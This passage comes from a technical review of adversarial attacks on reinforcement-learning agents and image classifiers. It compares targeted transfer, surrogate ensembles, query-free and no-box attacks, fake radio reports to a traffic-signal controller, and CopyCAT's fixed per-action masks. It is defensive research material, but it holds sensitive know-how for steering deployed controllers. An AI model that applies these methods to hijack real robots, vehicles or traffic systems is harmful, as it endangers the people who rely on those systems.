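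Agents may have more fragmented regions, however. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) drew a similar map for an agent trained with A3C, around one frame of Pong. The map was fragmented, and small changes to the frame switched the agent from one action to another. Some of Pong's six actions have identical effects, but the map stayed fragmented after Kos and Song merged these into "up", "down" and "do nothing". If other agents' regions are like this, a perturbation could easily produce the attacker's chosen action on the surrogate but a different action on the victim. One frame is weak evidence, though, and Kos and Song tested neither transfer nor targeted attacks. Their attack experiments measured lost reward.

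Korkmaz found that fixed perturbations often push the agent towards one action. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changed decisions went to the same action, compared with 35% in James Bond and 19% in Time Pilot. In James Bond, repeating one perturbation did more damage than computing a new one for every input (61% of the score gap against 10%), because the repeated one kept pushing the agent towards an action that stopped it from jumping far enough. But these actions, like the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, were not chosen in advance.

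### Attacking several surrogates at once

One remedy is to build the perturbation on several surrogates together. If Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the wanted label for the perturbed image x′, Liu and colleagues minimise

−log(α₁J₁(x′) + α₂J₂(x′) + … + αₖJₖ(x′))

where the weights α add up to 1. (They used equal weights. The full formula has another term that penalises large changes, but they switched it off.) A peculiarity of one surrogate can raise only one term of the sum, so the method favours changes that work on several.

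They built perturbations on four of their five networks and tested them on the fifth. The fifth network gave the target label on 38% to 46% of images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The best result with a single surrogate had been 4%. The ResNets were probably fooled most often because two of the surrogates were also ResNets. They also tested images on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose networks and training data they did not know. By their own judgement, Clarifai gave a label close to the target on 18% of the targeted images built on the ensemble and 2% of those built on VGG-16 alone.

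CopyCAT, a later method that steers agents with fixed masks, has a black-box version that extends this idea. The CopyCAT paper mistakenly credits the ensemble method, which attacks the average prediction of several models, to Kos and Song, whose paper contains no ensemble and no surrogate. The method is in a paper by Liu and colleagues, which has a similar title and shares an author, Dawn Song. Wang and colleagues also credit the method to Liu and colleagues.

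The 2016 results don't hold for every victim. Wang and colleagues built perturbations on four convolutional networks and tested them on four vision transformers. They also tested newer methods, two of which use ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Aim | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | any wrong label | 32.2 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 65.3 |
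| Plain ensemble | chosen label | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MBA | chosen label | 14.8 | 27.1 | 68.5 | 52.3 |
| CFM (ResNet-50 only) | chosen label | 21.6 | 38.1 | 63.7 | 46.0 |
| L2T (ResNet-50 only) | chosen label | 41.5 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 84.3 |

With the plain ensemble, the gap between the two aims is as wide as the one Liu and colleagues found for single surrogates. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues used smaller perturbations. They limited each pixel's change to 16 brightness levels out of 255, whereas the 2016 ensemble perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 30. Transformers also differ more from the surrogates than convolutional networks differ from one another, which may also contribute to the gap.

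Newer methods close much of the gap. MBA replaces a few fixed surrogates with many variants of a surrogate, sampled after a single round of fine-tuning. CFM computes the perturbation while mixing internal features of other, clean images into those of the perturbed image, so the perturbation has to work despite the interference. L2T, which transforms the image before passing it to the surrogate, produced the chosen label, one out of 1,000, on 42% to 94% of images. The 2016 finding that targeted perturbations from a single surrogate almost never transfer therefore no longer holds for image classifiers.

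These attacks ran for 300 steps per image, which is far too slow to repeat at every decision of a game, and unlike a fixed mask, each perturbation had to work on only one image. Against an adversarially trained network, all but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark's table succeeded on at most 0.3% of images. The exception, a method called OPS, succeeded on 45.2%, but it did much worse than L2T on the transformers.

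### Building on features that networks share

A perturbation should transfer better if it changes features that many networks use. Adversarially trained networks cannot rely on faint patterns that a small perturbation would erase, so they use sturdier ones, called robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that different networks are more likely to share robust features, and that attackers should therefore use robust networks as surrogates. In its experiments on image classifiers, targeted perturbations from an ordinary surrogate were largely ineffective, and the success rate rose sharply as the surrogate became more robust.

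Later tests do not show that perturbations built on robust surrogates generally transfer better. In *RobustBlack* (2024), robust surrogates did worse than ordinary ones in every black-box attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, by 35 percentage points on average. A universal perturbation succeeded on 7.1% of images with an ordinary surrogate and 0.7% with a robust one. Against robust victims, robust surrogates did better, by about 6 points. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its perturbations transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. It compared only about ten surrogates, all defended networks, so even a correlation of 0.5 could be chance. An attacker would probably have to know how the victim was trained, or prepare perturbations from both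 kinds of surrogate.

Changing the surrogate can also help perturbations transfer. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) describes a method, DRA, that does this before computing the perturbation. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a robust network as the victim, DRA's targeted attack succeeded on 24.2% of images, compared with 0.2% for an earlier method.

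### Choosing a surrogate, or doing without one

An attacker who cannot test perturbations on the victim has to guess which surrogate will work. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares 3,540 pairings among 60 detectors of faked images. Perturbations transferred better between detectors that shared a network design or training data, but which of these mattered more depended on the attack. Some detectors that looked safe against one surrogate were vulnerable to another, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that a victim is secure. The best pairing in a large table also overstates what an attacker could expect from a single try.

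Some attackers avoid the transfer problem by learning from the victim's own responses. Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that transfer "is not always guaranteed". They instead train an attacking agent on feedback from the victim to find natural-looking changes to its input, and they measure success by lost reward. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, also train their attack by querying the victim, but they measure whether it takes an intended action. They pushed only one component of a simulated walking robot's action into a chosen range, and succeeded 91.3% of the time. The attacker must be able to query the victim many times beforehand.

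## How little can the attacker know about the victim?

Pong is public, so an attacker can train as many surrogate agents on it as their computing power allows. A controller for a particular warehouse or road junction is harder to copy, because outsiders usually cannot access the environment in which it learned. Many papers define "black-box" without considering this problem. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the black-box attacker cannot see the victim's policy but can interact with the clean environment. An attacker without the environment has to learn about the victim in other ways, such as listening to its signals, sending it inputs and reading its responses, or studying recordings.

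### Early substitutes for a trained surrogate

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019) tested two substitutes on an agent that drove a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. For the first, the attacker collects the victim's inputs and actions, then trains a surrogate network to imitate the victim by predicting the action from the input.

The second substitute, called finite differences, estimates the gradient from the victim's outputs, without a surrogate. The attacker makes one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and records the victim's output each time. The difference between the two outputs, divided by the difference in brightness, approximates the gradient for that pixel. At two queries per pixel, estimating one gradient for an 84 × 84 image took 84 × 84 × 2 = 14,112 queries. A variant that measures only a sample of the pixels took about 1,000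 to 6,000 queries and worked about as well.

Perturbations made with either substitute did more damage than those transferred from separately trained agents. Imitation may have worked better because an imitator is fitted to this particular victim's decisions, whereas a separately trained agent is only good at the same task. The advantage may instead come from supervised training itself, which also produced the more transferable perturbations in later experiments on image classifiers. Xiao and colleagues compared attacks by the reward the victim lost, so their results don't show whether an imitator also gives the attacker a better choice of action.

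Finite differences also require outputs that change gradually with the input. If the victim reveals only which of a few actions it takes, a tiny change to one pixel will almost never change that action, so the attacker learns almost nothing even from thousands of queries.

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), the attacker steals the victim's policy by imitating it, then uses the copy to attack the original. But this attacker has a replica of the environment and sees the rewards, so it lacks only the victim's network.

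In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019), the attacker has no access to the environment either and can only eavesdrop on the signals between it and the victim. The paper defines four cases, named after what the attacker overhears: states (S), states and rewards (SR), states and actions (SA), or all three (SRA). The attacker trains a surrogate on a task related to the victim's, then relies on perturbations made against the surrogate transferring to the victim.

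An attacker who sees only states has no actions to imitate. They could instead train the surrogate to predict the next frame, and hope that it learns to rely on the same image features as the victim. Disturbing those features may lower the victim's score, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the victim's action, because targeted FGSM needs the gradient of a loss L(x, a*), and a network that predicts frames has no output for the action a*. The attacker would first have to infer the victim's actions from their effects, for example by noting that the paddle is lower in the next frame.

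### Delayed effects

Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, predicted the victim's actions several steps ahead using a sequence-to-sequence model, a type then common in machine translation. The model maps a sequence of past observations to a sequence of future actions. The attacker can train it without training another reinforcement-learning agent on the same task.

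With these predictions, an attacker can mount what Zhao and colleagues call a time-bomb attack, perturbing the current frame so that the victim's action changes after a set delay. This suits an attacker who perturbs frames at the camera and cannot edit those the victim has already stored. The attack's success depended on the game and the victim's training algorithm.

A delayed change of action gives the attacker some control over when the victim goes wrong, but not over what it does instead. The perturbation itself can also act for only a limited time. In a DQN with a stack of four frames, a perturbed frame leaves the input after four decisions, so any later effect has to come from the game having taken a different course.

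### Practising on the victim beforehand

In *SEBA* (2025), Huang and colleagues made all their queries before the attack. They trained a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for each frame, against already trained victims. The victims controlled simulated bodies in five tasks and saw only images. Their actions were continuous, meaning each was a set of numbers rather than a choice from a list.

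Training the generator took 160,000 interactions with the environment and 800,000 queries to the victim, but the attack itself needs no queries. SimBA and Square, two attacks that search for each perturbation by trying out changes on the victim, used 400 and 202 queries at every step. The generator therefore uses fewer queries in total than SimBA once an attack runs past 2,000 steps, and fewer than Square after about 4,000. It also suits an attacker who cannot query the victim once it is in service.

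*SEBA* doesn't need the victim's weights, but it does need plenty of access to a working victim and an environment to run it in. An attacker could collect those 800,000 answers in a workshop after buying the same model of robot, but probably couldn't collect them if the only copy were in another company's building.

*SEBA*'s targeted attack succeeded 91.3% of the time on a walking robot, but the test checked only whether one component of the action, such as the force at one joint, fell within a chosen interval. The success rate also depends on the interval's width, because a wide interval is easier to hit and an undisturbed robot's action may often fall within it.

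To impose a target policy, the attacker would have to control every joint at once. Suppose a robot has six joints and the attacker can place each one in its target interval 91.3% of the time. If the successes were independent, all six joints would be in their intervals at about 58% of steps (0.913⁶). The real figure could be lower, because a single perturbation would have to meet all six goals within the same budget, or higher, if successes on different joints tend to coincide.

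### Learning from recordings

The attack by Fan and colleagues on safe robot controllers uses recordings of the task being done safely instead of queries to the victim. These recordings can come from another controller, in which case the attacker has information about the task but none about the victim.

The attacker uses a surrogate policy to predict how the victim would respond to a perturbed observation, and a constraint model to estimate how close the result comes to breaking a safety rule. At each control step, the attacker tests candidate perturbations on these models before sending the victim the final version. The attacker gets no feedback on whether the real robot has broken a rule. Fan and colleagues used the true safety rules only to evaluate the attack.

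Safe demonstrations contain no violations, so the attacker has to infer what is forbidden from what the demonstrator avoided. The surrogate policy has a similar problem, because the recordings show how a controller acts in safe situations and the attack is meant to cause unsafe ones. The further the attack pushes the robot off its usual course, the less useful the recordings are for predicting what the robot will do next. This attacker also has an environment to practise in, which can help more with inferring what is forbidden than with predicting the victim's actions, because the environment does not contain the victim.

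The same difficulty would affect an attacker with a target policy. If a victim always drives on the main road, its recordings contain little about how it behaves in side streets, so a target policy that leads into a side street soon leaves the surrogate without relevant data. Fan and colleagues did not set out to test this. Their attack seeks violations of any kind, so it can take whichever is nearest.

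Their attacker is poorly informed but has an excellent channel, since it can read and change every number in each observation. (The limit on each change applies to the raw readings, before the victim rescales them, so a given value of ε may be tiny for one robot and large for another.)

### Attacking without any model of the victim

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) examines what an attacker can do with too little information to train a surrogate. The victims are teams of agents that have to cooperate, for example by all shooting at the same enemy. The attacker knows how many agents there are, how many numbers each one observes, and the range of those numbers. It cannot see actions or rewards, query the agents, or use their training environment.

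In Misalign, the first of two attacks, the attacker can read and change the agents' observations. Cooperating agents usually observe related things, so a network can learn to predict one agent's observation from the others'. The attacker trains such a network, then looks for the perturbation that makes its predictions least accurate. This gives the agents inconsistent views of the situation. For example, two agents may each see a different enemy as the weakest and split their fire.

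The second attack, Hadamard, is for an attacker who can add perturbations but cannot read anything. It gives each agent a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε. The patterns of any two agents are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero. For two agents that each observe four numbers, the patterns could be (+, +, +, +) and (+, −, +, −). The attack is meant to push the agents' perceptions in unrelated directions without the attacker knowing what any of them perceives. The construction works for lengths that are powers of two, so when each agent observes 15 numbers, the attack changes only eight of them.

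Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks in three benchmarks: collecting food on a grid, moving shelves in a warehouse, and fighting battles in StarCraft. They compared them with a white-box attack, random noise, and an imitation attack, which used a surrogate trained on the victims' observations and actions. In six of the ten food-collecting tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat the imitation attack. In two of the six StarCraft battles, Misalign did almost as well as the white-box attack. Hadamard consistently beat random noise in the first two benchmarks but barely beat it in three of the StarCraft battles.

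Misalign still worked well when the attacker had recorded only 1,000 steps, and recording up to 100,000 did not reliably improve it. The comparison with imitation may make the new attacks look better than they are, because the imitation surrogate learned from only 5,000 steps and an attacker who can record actions could often record for longer.

These attacks work because a team can fail in many ways and the attacker will accept any of them. Andam and colleagues report "targeted" attacks, but by this they mean attacks on a few selected agents, not attacks meant to cause a selected action. An attacker who sees only observations can measure how much the agents' views disagree, but has no comparable way to measure whether a perturbation will make an agent go left.

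### Fake reports to a traffic signal

Unlike the studies so far, which vary only the attacker's knowledge, *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) also restricts the attacker's channel. The victim controls the lights at a junction and relies on reports that vehicles send by radio. The attacker is a single participant that sees only the traffic on its own approach to the junction and can send a limited number of fake reports. According to the study, earlier attacks on such controllers assumed much more, such as access to the network's gradients, a view of all the traffic, or many vehicles acting together.

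*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) had already suggested that an attacker doesn't need to know the controller's internal logic. A surrogate model learned to predict how long each phase of the lights would stay green, and did so well enough to run the simulated junction in place of the real controller. The attacker then used the surrogate to choose which fake vehicle trajectories to send, in five-hour simulations with identical traffic. With at most ten fake trajectories, the attacker could cause what the study calls severe consequences.

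The 2026 study provides data on whether the attacker needed the surrogate. The table shows the traffic delay in seconds under each attack.

| Attacker | Delay (approx.) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5 |
| Random inflation of the reports | 10 |
| Black-box surrogate, fake reports only | 15–16 |
| Fixed rule with no knowledge of the victim, fake reports only | 17 |
| White-box, fake reports only | 17 |
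| White-box, unconstrained | 56 |

The unconstrained white-box attacker adds about 51 seconds to the normal delay. Restricting it to fake reports it could really send reduces the added delay to about 12 seconds. If the attacker also knows nothing about the model, the added delay falls by at most another two seconds, and it doesn't fall if the attacker follows the fixed rule. In this experiment, restricting which reports the attacker could send limited the damage far more than hiding the model did.

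With only the attacker's partial view of the traffic, the surrogate predicted the controller's decisions correctly about 79% of the time, whereas a surrogate with a full view reached 99%. The lower accuracy seems to have mattered little. The rule's lead over the surrogate is too small to conclude that knowing less is an advantage.

The rule probably works partly because it exploits the victim's task. Any useful controller must give more green time where traffic appears heavier, whatever its weights. An attacker who understands this can roughly predict how the controller will respond to a false queue without having seen its network. The choice of false queues still matters, since random inflation adds only about five seconds of delay, less than half as much as the rule.

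Knowing less about the victim can still weaken an attack. The table has no unconstrained black-box attacker, so it cannot show how much of the 56 seconds depends on knowing the network. When Huang, Papernot and colleagues let attackers change every pixel of Atari games, those who knew less about the victim did less damage. An attacker who can change much of the input has many possible perturbations that can only be found with a good model of the victim, whereas one who can change very little may have so few effective options that a simple rule finds them too.

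### Does the traffic result hold for targeted control?

All the delays in the table measure disruption. To see why control could be different, write Δ for the set of changes that the channel allows. In state s, the attacker can bring about the actions

A(s) = {π(s + δ) : δ in Δ}

and no others. For disruption, nearly any harmful action in this set will do. A target policy requires that π*(s) is in the set, and also that the attacker finds a δ that produces it. The channel and the victim settle the first condition. If the wanted action is not in A(s), a white-box attacker fails as well. Knowledge of the victim matters for the second.

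Suppose an attacker can send any one of 1,000 fake reports, of which 300 would cause serious delay and only five would produce the traffic-light phase the attacker wants. A white-box attacker can find a suitable report for either goal. An attacker who picks at random causes serious delay 30% of the time but gets the wanted phase only 0.5% of the time. Although the channel is the same, not knowing the victim is a much greater handicap when the attacker wants a specific phase. The same asymmetry makes targeted perturbations transfer less well than untargeted ones.

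An attacker may need to know less about the victim when the input has a clear meaning. An attacker who wants a green light can report a long queue on their own approach to the junction, and one who wants a car to brake can make it perceive an obstacle. In both cases, the attacker picks a false situation in which a competent victim would take the wanted action. The attacker must understand the task and have a way to give the victim convincing false input. This method can only produce actions that make sense in some situation the attacker can fake. Faint changes to pixels have no such meaning, and their effect depends on the victim's weights.

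The traffic study offers little evidence of such control. According to its abstract, the surrogate gives the attacker "directional control", meaning that the attacker can choose between a selfish aim and a disruptive one. Yet every method of composing fake reports, whatever its aim, delayed the other approaches far more than the attacker's own. That outcome suits a selfish attacker, but the evidence of control would be stronger if the attacker could also produce the opposite outcome on demand.

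*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) provides the best evidence that control is possible without the victim's weights. The attacker wants to steer a trained victim towards a whole target policy, for example to make an autonomous car slow down at a certain crossing and cause congestion there. The paper defines a black-box attacker as one that sees the victim's inputs and actions, and a no-box attacker as one that sees only the inputs.

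Their method, the Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA), trains a second policy, ν, that takes the true state s and replaces it with a false one, ŝ, close to the original. The victim then acts on ŝ. Together they behave like a single policy, which takes action a in state s with probability

(π∘ν)(a | s) = Σ ν(ŝ | s) π(a | ŝ)

where the sum runs over the possible false states. The attacker wants this combined policy to match the target policy. Ordinary imitation learning would adjust the combined policy by computing gradients through all of it, including the victim, and that requires the victim's weights.

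Yamabe and colleagues get around this by treating the victim as part of the environment. The attacker's action is to choose ŝ. The victim then responds, and the world moves to a new state. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the gradient of its environment, so a standard algorithm can train ν by trial and error. They prove that, with a suitable reward, the ν that maximizes it also brings the combined policy closest to the target.

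The reward comes from another network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the attacked victim's behaviour from demonstrations of the target behaviour. The attacker's reward is higher when the discriminator confuses the two. A false state outside the permitted range incurs a large penalty. The attacker only has to carry out the target behaviour a few times to make the demonstrations. In the no-box case, the demonstrations can consist of states alone, because the sequence of states reflects what the victim did.

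In experiments with simulated robots and grid worlds, even the no-box attack was competitive with baselines with white-box access to the victim. This is a much stronger result for targeted control than any in the traffic study, because the goal was a whole behaviour. An attacker can therefore succeed without the victim's weights, and even without directly observing its actions.

The no-box attacker still needs a great deal of access. It learns by repeatedly feeding false states to the victim and observing what happens, so the victim has to be running and exposed to failed attempts while ν is still learning. An attacker with a copy of the victim can train in private, but one without a copy would have to train on the real system, where early failures could reveal the attack. The attacks of Fan and colleagues and Andam and colleagues don't need this training, but they can only cause disruption.

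## How can one fixed mask per action steer an agent?

An attacker can steer an agent with a small set of patterns prepared in advance, one for each possible action. At every decision, the attacker adds the pattern for the action it wants the agent to take. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020) developed this attack in *CopyCAT*. In white-box tests on Atari games, the victim took the intended action more than 99% of the time. The paper also tests a version that does not need the victim's weights, but only on one game.

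### Making and using the masks

Suppose the victim plays Space Invaders, which has six actions. The attacker then needs six masks, each a grid of 84 × 84 numbers that it can add to a single frame. To prepare them, it records 10,000 observations, together with the older frames that the victim held in memory at each moment. For every action a, it then looks for the mask δₐ that maximises

average of π(a | m, o + δₐ) − λ‖δₐ‖

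o is a recorded frame, m stands for the older frames that go with it, and the average is over all the recordings. The first term is the probability that the victim takes action a when the mask is on the newest frame. The second term penalizes the mask's size, where ‖δₐ‖ is the square root of the sum of the mask's squared entries and λ sets the penalty's weight. Each entry of the mask must also be between −ε and ε.

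*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the same aim of making action a as probable as possible over the recorded observations. The formula printed in the CopyCAT paper is meant to be maximised, but it adds the size term instead of subtracting it. With a positive λ, this would favour larger masks and tend to push their entries to the limit ε. The example mask in the paper is far smaller than that, so the search must have penalised size.

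An attacker with the victim's weights can solve this problem by gradient ascent. The attacker adds the current mask to a batch of recorded frames, computes how changing each entry would affect the average probability of action a, moves the mask a little in the direction that raises it, and clips any entry whose size exceeds ε. Because all frames share one mask, changes that help on some frames and hurt on others largely cancel, and the remaining pattern favours action a in most situations. Schott and colleagues estimate that this takes tens to thousands of forward and backward passes through the network, all before the attack begins.

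During the attack, every decision then takes three steps:

1. The attacker reads the clean frame and adds it to its own record of recent clean frames.
2. It runs the target policy on that record, which gives an action a.
3. It adds δₐ to the frame and passes the result to the victim.

The masks depend on the victim but not on the target policy, so an attacker who has them can switch to a different target policy, even mid-game, without computing new masks.

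The attack requires a list of separate actions. A robot arm with six joints has no such list because each joint moves over a continuous range. If an attacker divided each range into only ten levels, there would be a million combinations, each needing its own mask. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) built universal perturbations for two simulated walking robots, which also have continuous actions, by lowering the value that the victim's own critic network assigns to the perturbed state. They point out that a lower value does not guarantee a worse action, let alone one that the attacker has chosen.

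### Masks on the older frames

CopyCAT is designed for an attacker who can change each frame on its way to the victim but cannot change the frames already stored. Tekgul and Marchal make the same assumption about their attacker. Because of this restriction, the attacker uses the masks on different inputs from those it prepared them on. The three older frames are clean during preparation, but during the attack they already carry the masks chosen for the victim's last three actions.

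If the target policy calls for "left" three times and then "right", the newest frame carries the "right" mask, but the other three still carry the "left" mask. If the new mask shifts the victim's preference by 0.7 towards "right" and each old mask shifts it by 0.2 towards "left", the net shift towards "right" is only 0.1. When the target policy repeats an action, the old masks may instead add to the new mask's effect. The recordings contain none of the possible combinations of masks on the three older frames, of which there are 6³ = 216 with six actions and 18³ = 5,832 with 18 actions.

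An attacker could reduce the mismatch by putting randomly chosen masks on the older frames while preparing the new one. The high match rates suggest that this was not necessary in the games tested. A DQN may rely mostly on the newest frame, or the new mask may be strong enough to outweigh the old ones. The match rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparing failures just after the target policy changes action with failures during a run of identical actions would be more informative.

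Attackers who only want to cause failure can avoid the problem by never changing the pattern. Tekgul and Marchal tested two versions of this. UAP-O puts the same pattern on every frame, so a frame's age doesn't matter. With a budget of 0.01, it reduced a DQN's average Pong score from 21 to −19.8. UAP-S uses a separate pattern for each position in the stack and lowered the score slightly further, to −21. However, if successive stacks overlap, as they do in a standard DQN, the newest frame at one decision becomes the second newest at the next and then carries the wrong pattern. Neither design would help an attacker with a target policy, who has to change masks whenever the wanted action changes.

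The recordings may also lack situations that arise during the attack. If they come from the victim's ordinary play, they show only the situations its own policy leads to, and a different target policy may lead it to others. In a game with several levels, a stronger target policy would take the victim to screens it had never reached by itself, and the masks would have to work there too.

### Making a DQN play like Rainbow

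Hussenot and colleagues tested CopyCAT on Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. The victim was a DQN, and the target policy came from Rainbow, a stronger successor that combines several improvements to DQN's training. They compared the masks with targeted FGSM, which also changed only the newest frame but computed a new perturbation each time.

The masks made the DQN take Rainbow's action more than 99% of the time. On Space Invaders, FGSM never got above about 75%. At 15 decisions a second, a match rate of exactly 99% would mean a wrong action about every seven seconds. The match rate also doesn't show whether the wrong actions came at important moments.

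The fixed mask did better than the perturbation FGSM computed for each frame. FGSM does not find the best perturbation within the budget. It takes one large step in a direction computed at the clean frame, and that direction may no longer lead towards the wanted action by the end of the step. The search for a mask takes many small steps and recomputes the direction each time. Schott and colleagues, however, say that universal methods are generally less effective because they do not adapt to each observation. In principle, this is right for the best possible attacks. For any frame, the best perturbation must do at least as well as a shared mask within the same budget, because the attacker could always choose the shared mask.

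The 75% figure therefore comes from comparing the masks with a fast attack, not with the strongest attack that could adapt to each frame. An attacker who ran many gradient steps on every frame would probably match or beat the masks, but would need much more computation during the game.

The masks also changed the image less. In an example with ε = 0.03, the FGSM perturbation has a Euclidean length of 2.52 and the mask has a length of 0.78. The first number is easy to check. FGSM changes every pixel by the full 0.03, and there are 84 × 84 pixels, so the length is

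√(84 × 84 × 0.03²) = 84 × 0.03 = 2.52

The mask is about a third as long as the FGSM perturbation. Its root-mean-square change per pixel is 0.78 / 84 ≈ 0.009, a little over two of the 255 steps between black and white, whereas FGSM changes each pixel by nearly eight steps. A perturbation that used the full budget on only 676 of the 7,056 pixels and left the rest unchanged would also have a length of 0.78. Tekgul and Marchal likewise found that UAP-S and UAP-O gave smaller perturbations than FGSM for the same ε, because their procedure looks for the smallest change that works.

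### Why a higher score was the sign of success

An attack on an agent normally lowers its score, whether or not the attacker controls what the agent does. Hussenot and colleagues chose a target policy, Rainbow, that plays better than the victim, a DQN. An attack that only scrambles the DQN's choices should lower its score, so a rise towards Rainbow's score is much better evidence of control than a fall. In the 2017 policy-induction experiment, a low score was weak evidence of control because the target policy was to lose, and random play also loses.

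A higher score is incomplete evidence that the victim is following Rainbow's policy. Two policies may earn the same points in different ways, for example by shooting the invaders column by column or row by row, and some actions do not affect the score at all. The score might also rise if the victim followed Rainbow only at a few critical moments. The action-match rate addresses some of these problems, but it also needs a baseline, because two agents trained on the same game will agree on some actions without any attack.

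The attacker's goal may also have little to do with the game's reward. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *RAT* that reward is therefore too general a measure. In their example, a robot has to collect coins. An attacker who minimises the robot's reward will keep it away from the coins, but an attacker with a more specific goal may want it to walk into a bomb.

They also object to CopyCAT's starting point, a target policy that already exists. For Atari games, an attacker can train or download a strong agent. An attacker who wants a robot to do something unusual may find it hard to write down a reward that produces the behaviour. In RAT, people instead compare pairs of short recordings and say which is closer to what they want. If r̂ is the reward that the attacker is trying to learn, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over two recordings, the model assumes that a person prefers the first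 with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The attacker fits r̂ to the answers and trains a target policy on it, while a second network learns to perturb the victim's observations so that the victim's actions match the target policy's. This makes the target policy easier to specify, but someone still has to compare the recordings, and the policy needs an environment to learn in. An attacker could in principle get a target policy for CopyCAT the same way, if the actions come from a fixed list.

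Accounts of the CopyCAT results differ. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the constant perturbations as untargeted and attributes the DQN's near-Rainbow score on Space Invaders to targeted perturbations computed frame by frame. Tekgul and Marchal, as well as Schott and colleagues, describe one fixed perturbation per action, the method used in the 2020 paper.

### Why one pattern works on so many inputs

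A universal perturbation is easy to explain for a linear policy, because adding the same mask changes the output by the same amount for every input. Deep networks are not linear, so a fixed mask that works on them must depend on some other regularity.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pointed out that the shortest routes across the decision boundary roughly share a small subspace, and their method for building a universal perturbation uses this. The method goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose classification the current pattern already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image across the nearest boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and cuts the result back to the budget. It repeats the pass over the images until the pattern works on a large enough share of them.

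The method works because many images can be pushed in the same direction. If each image needed an unrelated direction, each correction would tend to undo the earlier ones. But the method always pushes toward the nearest boundary, so it doesn't control which wrong answer the network gives. A CopyCAT mask has to meet a stricter condition, because it must make the agent choose one particular action on inputs from all over the game.

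In a later study, *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed classifiers images and universal perturbations, first separately and then together. The output for the combination resembled the output for the perturbation much more than the output for the image. The researchers interpret this to mean that the perturbation contains dominant features and the image acts as noise added to them. On this view, the mask for "left" works because it contains a strong version of the features that normally make the network choose "left", and the real game screen is too weak a signal to override them.

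The two accounts are compatible, since a feature that the network uses on many inputs is also a direction in which many inputs can cross the same boundary. But the second account fits per-action masks better because it explains why a mask could favour a particular action and not just disrupt the agent's original choice.

Korkmaz's study of perturbations shared between games includes a linear model that shows when this should work for more than two actions. Each action a has a list of weights wₐ, and the agent takes the action for which the sum of weights times pixels is largest. To force an action b, the attacker adds η·w_b, a multiple of that action's own weights. This raises b's score by η‖w_b‖². It also raises the scores of other actions to the extent that their weights resemble w_b. Suppose that this is at most a fraction α of the gain for b, and that the agent never prefers another action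 to b by more than d. Then b wins in every situation as long as

η > d / ((1 − α)‖w_b‖²)

For example, let d = 2 and let w_b have a length of 10. If α = 0.2, the attacker needs η above 0.025, so the mask must be longer than 0.25. If α = 0.9, because another action has nearly the same weights, η must exceed 0.2 and the mask must be longer than 2, eight times as much. A fairly small mask can therefore force "left", but forcing "left" rather than "left and fire" could require a large one.

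There is a hint of this in Korkmaz's experiments. In Road Runner, a single perturbation pushed many decisions towards "left" and "left and fire", which together received 28% of all the changed decisions. In James Bond, a single perturbation moved decisions from many different actions to the same one, as a per-action mask should. But shared perturbations don't always act this way. In Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot, they mainly turned one particular action into one other. Such a perturbation might look powerful in an episode where the agent mostly chooses the first action, but would be of little use whenever the agent chose something else. Korkmaz did not optimise these perturbations to produce a chosen action, so the results don't show how often a suitable mask exists.

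For a mask to work in later episodes, the network's sensitive directions also have to stay the same from one episode to the next. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) computed the gradient at every state in a set of episodes, found the single direction that best fitted those gradients, and measured how well it fitted the gradients from a separate run. A score of 1 means the old direction fits the new run as well as any single direction could. The scores were 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in Bank Heist, 0.77 in Road Runner and 0.49 in Pong.

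The scores dropped when the agent's observations in the second run carried adversarial perturbations. With one standard perturbation method, the score fell to 0.28 in Bank Heist and 0.04 in Pong. This matters for CopyCAT because its masks are made from clean recordings, but the attack fills the victim's memory with perturbed frames. The measurements concern the directions that most easily make an agent abandon its current action, which differ from those that lead it to a chosen action, and they cover none of the three games in which Hussenot and colleagues tested their masks. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the 99% match rate would hold in every game.

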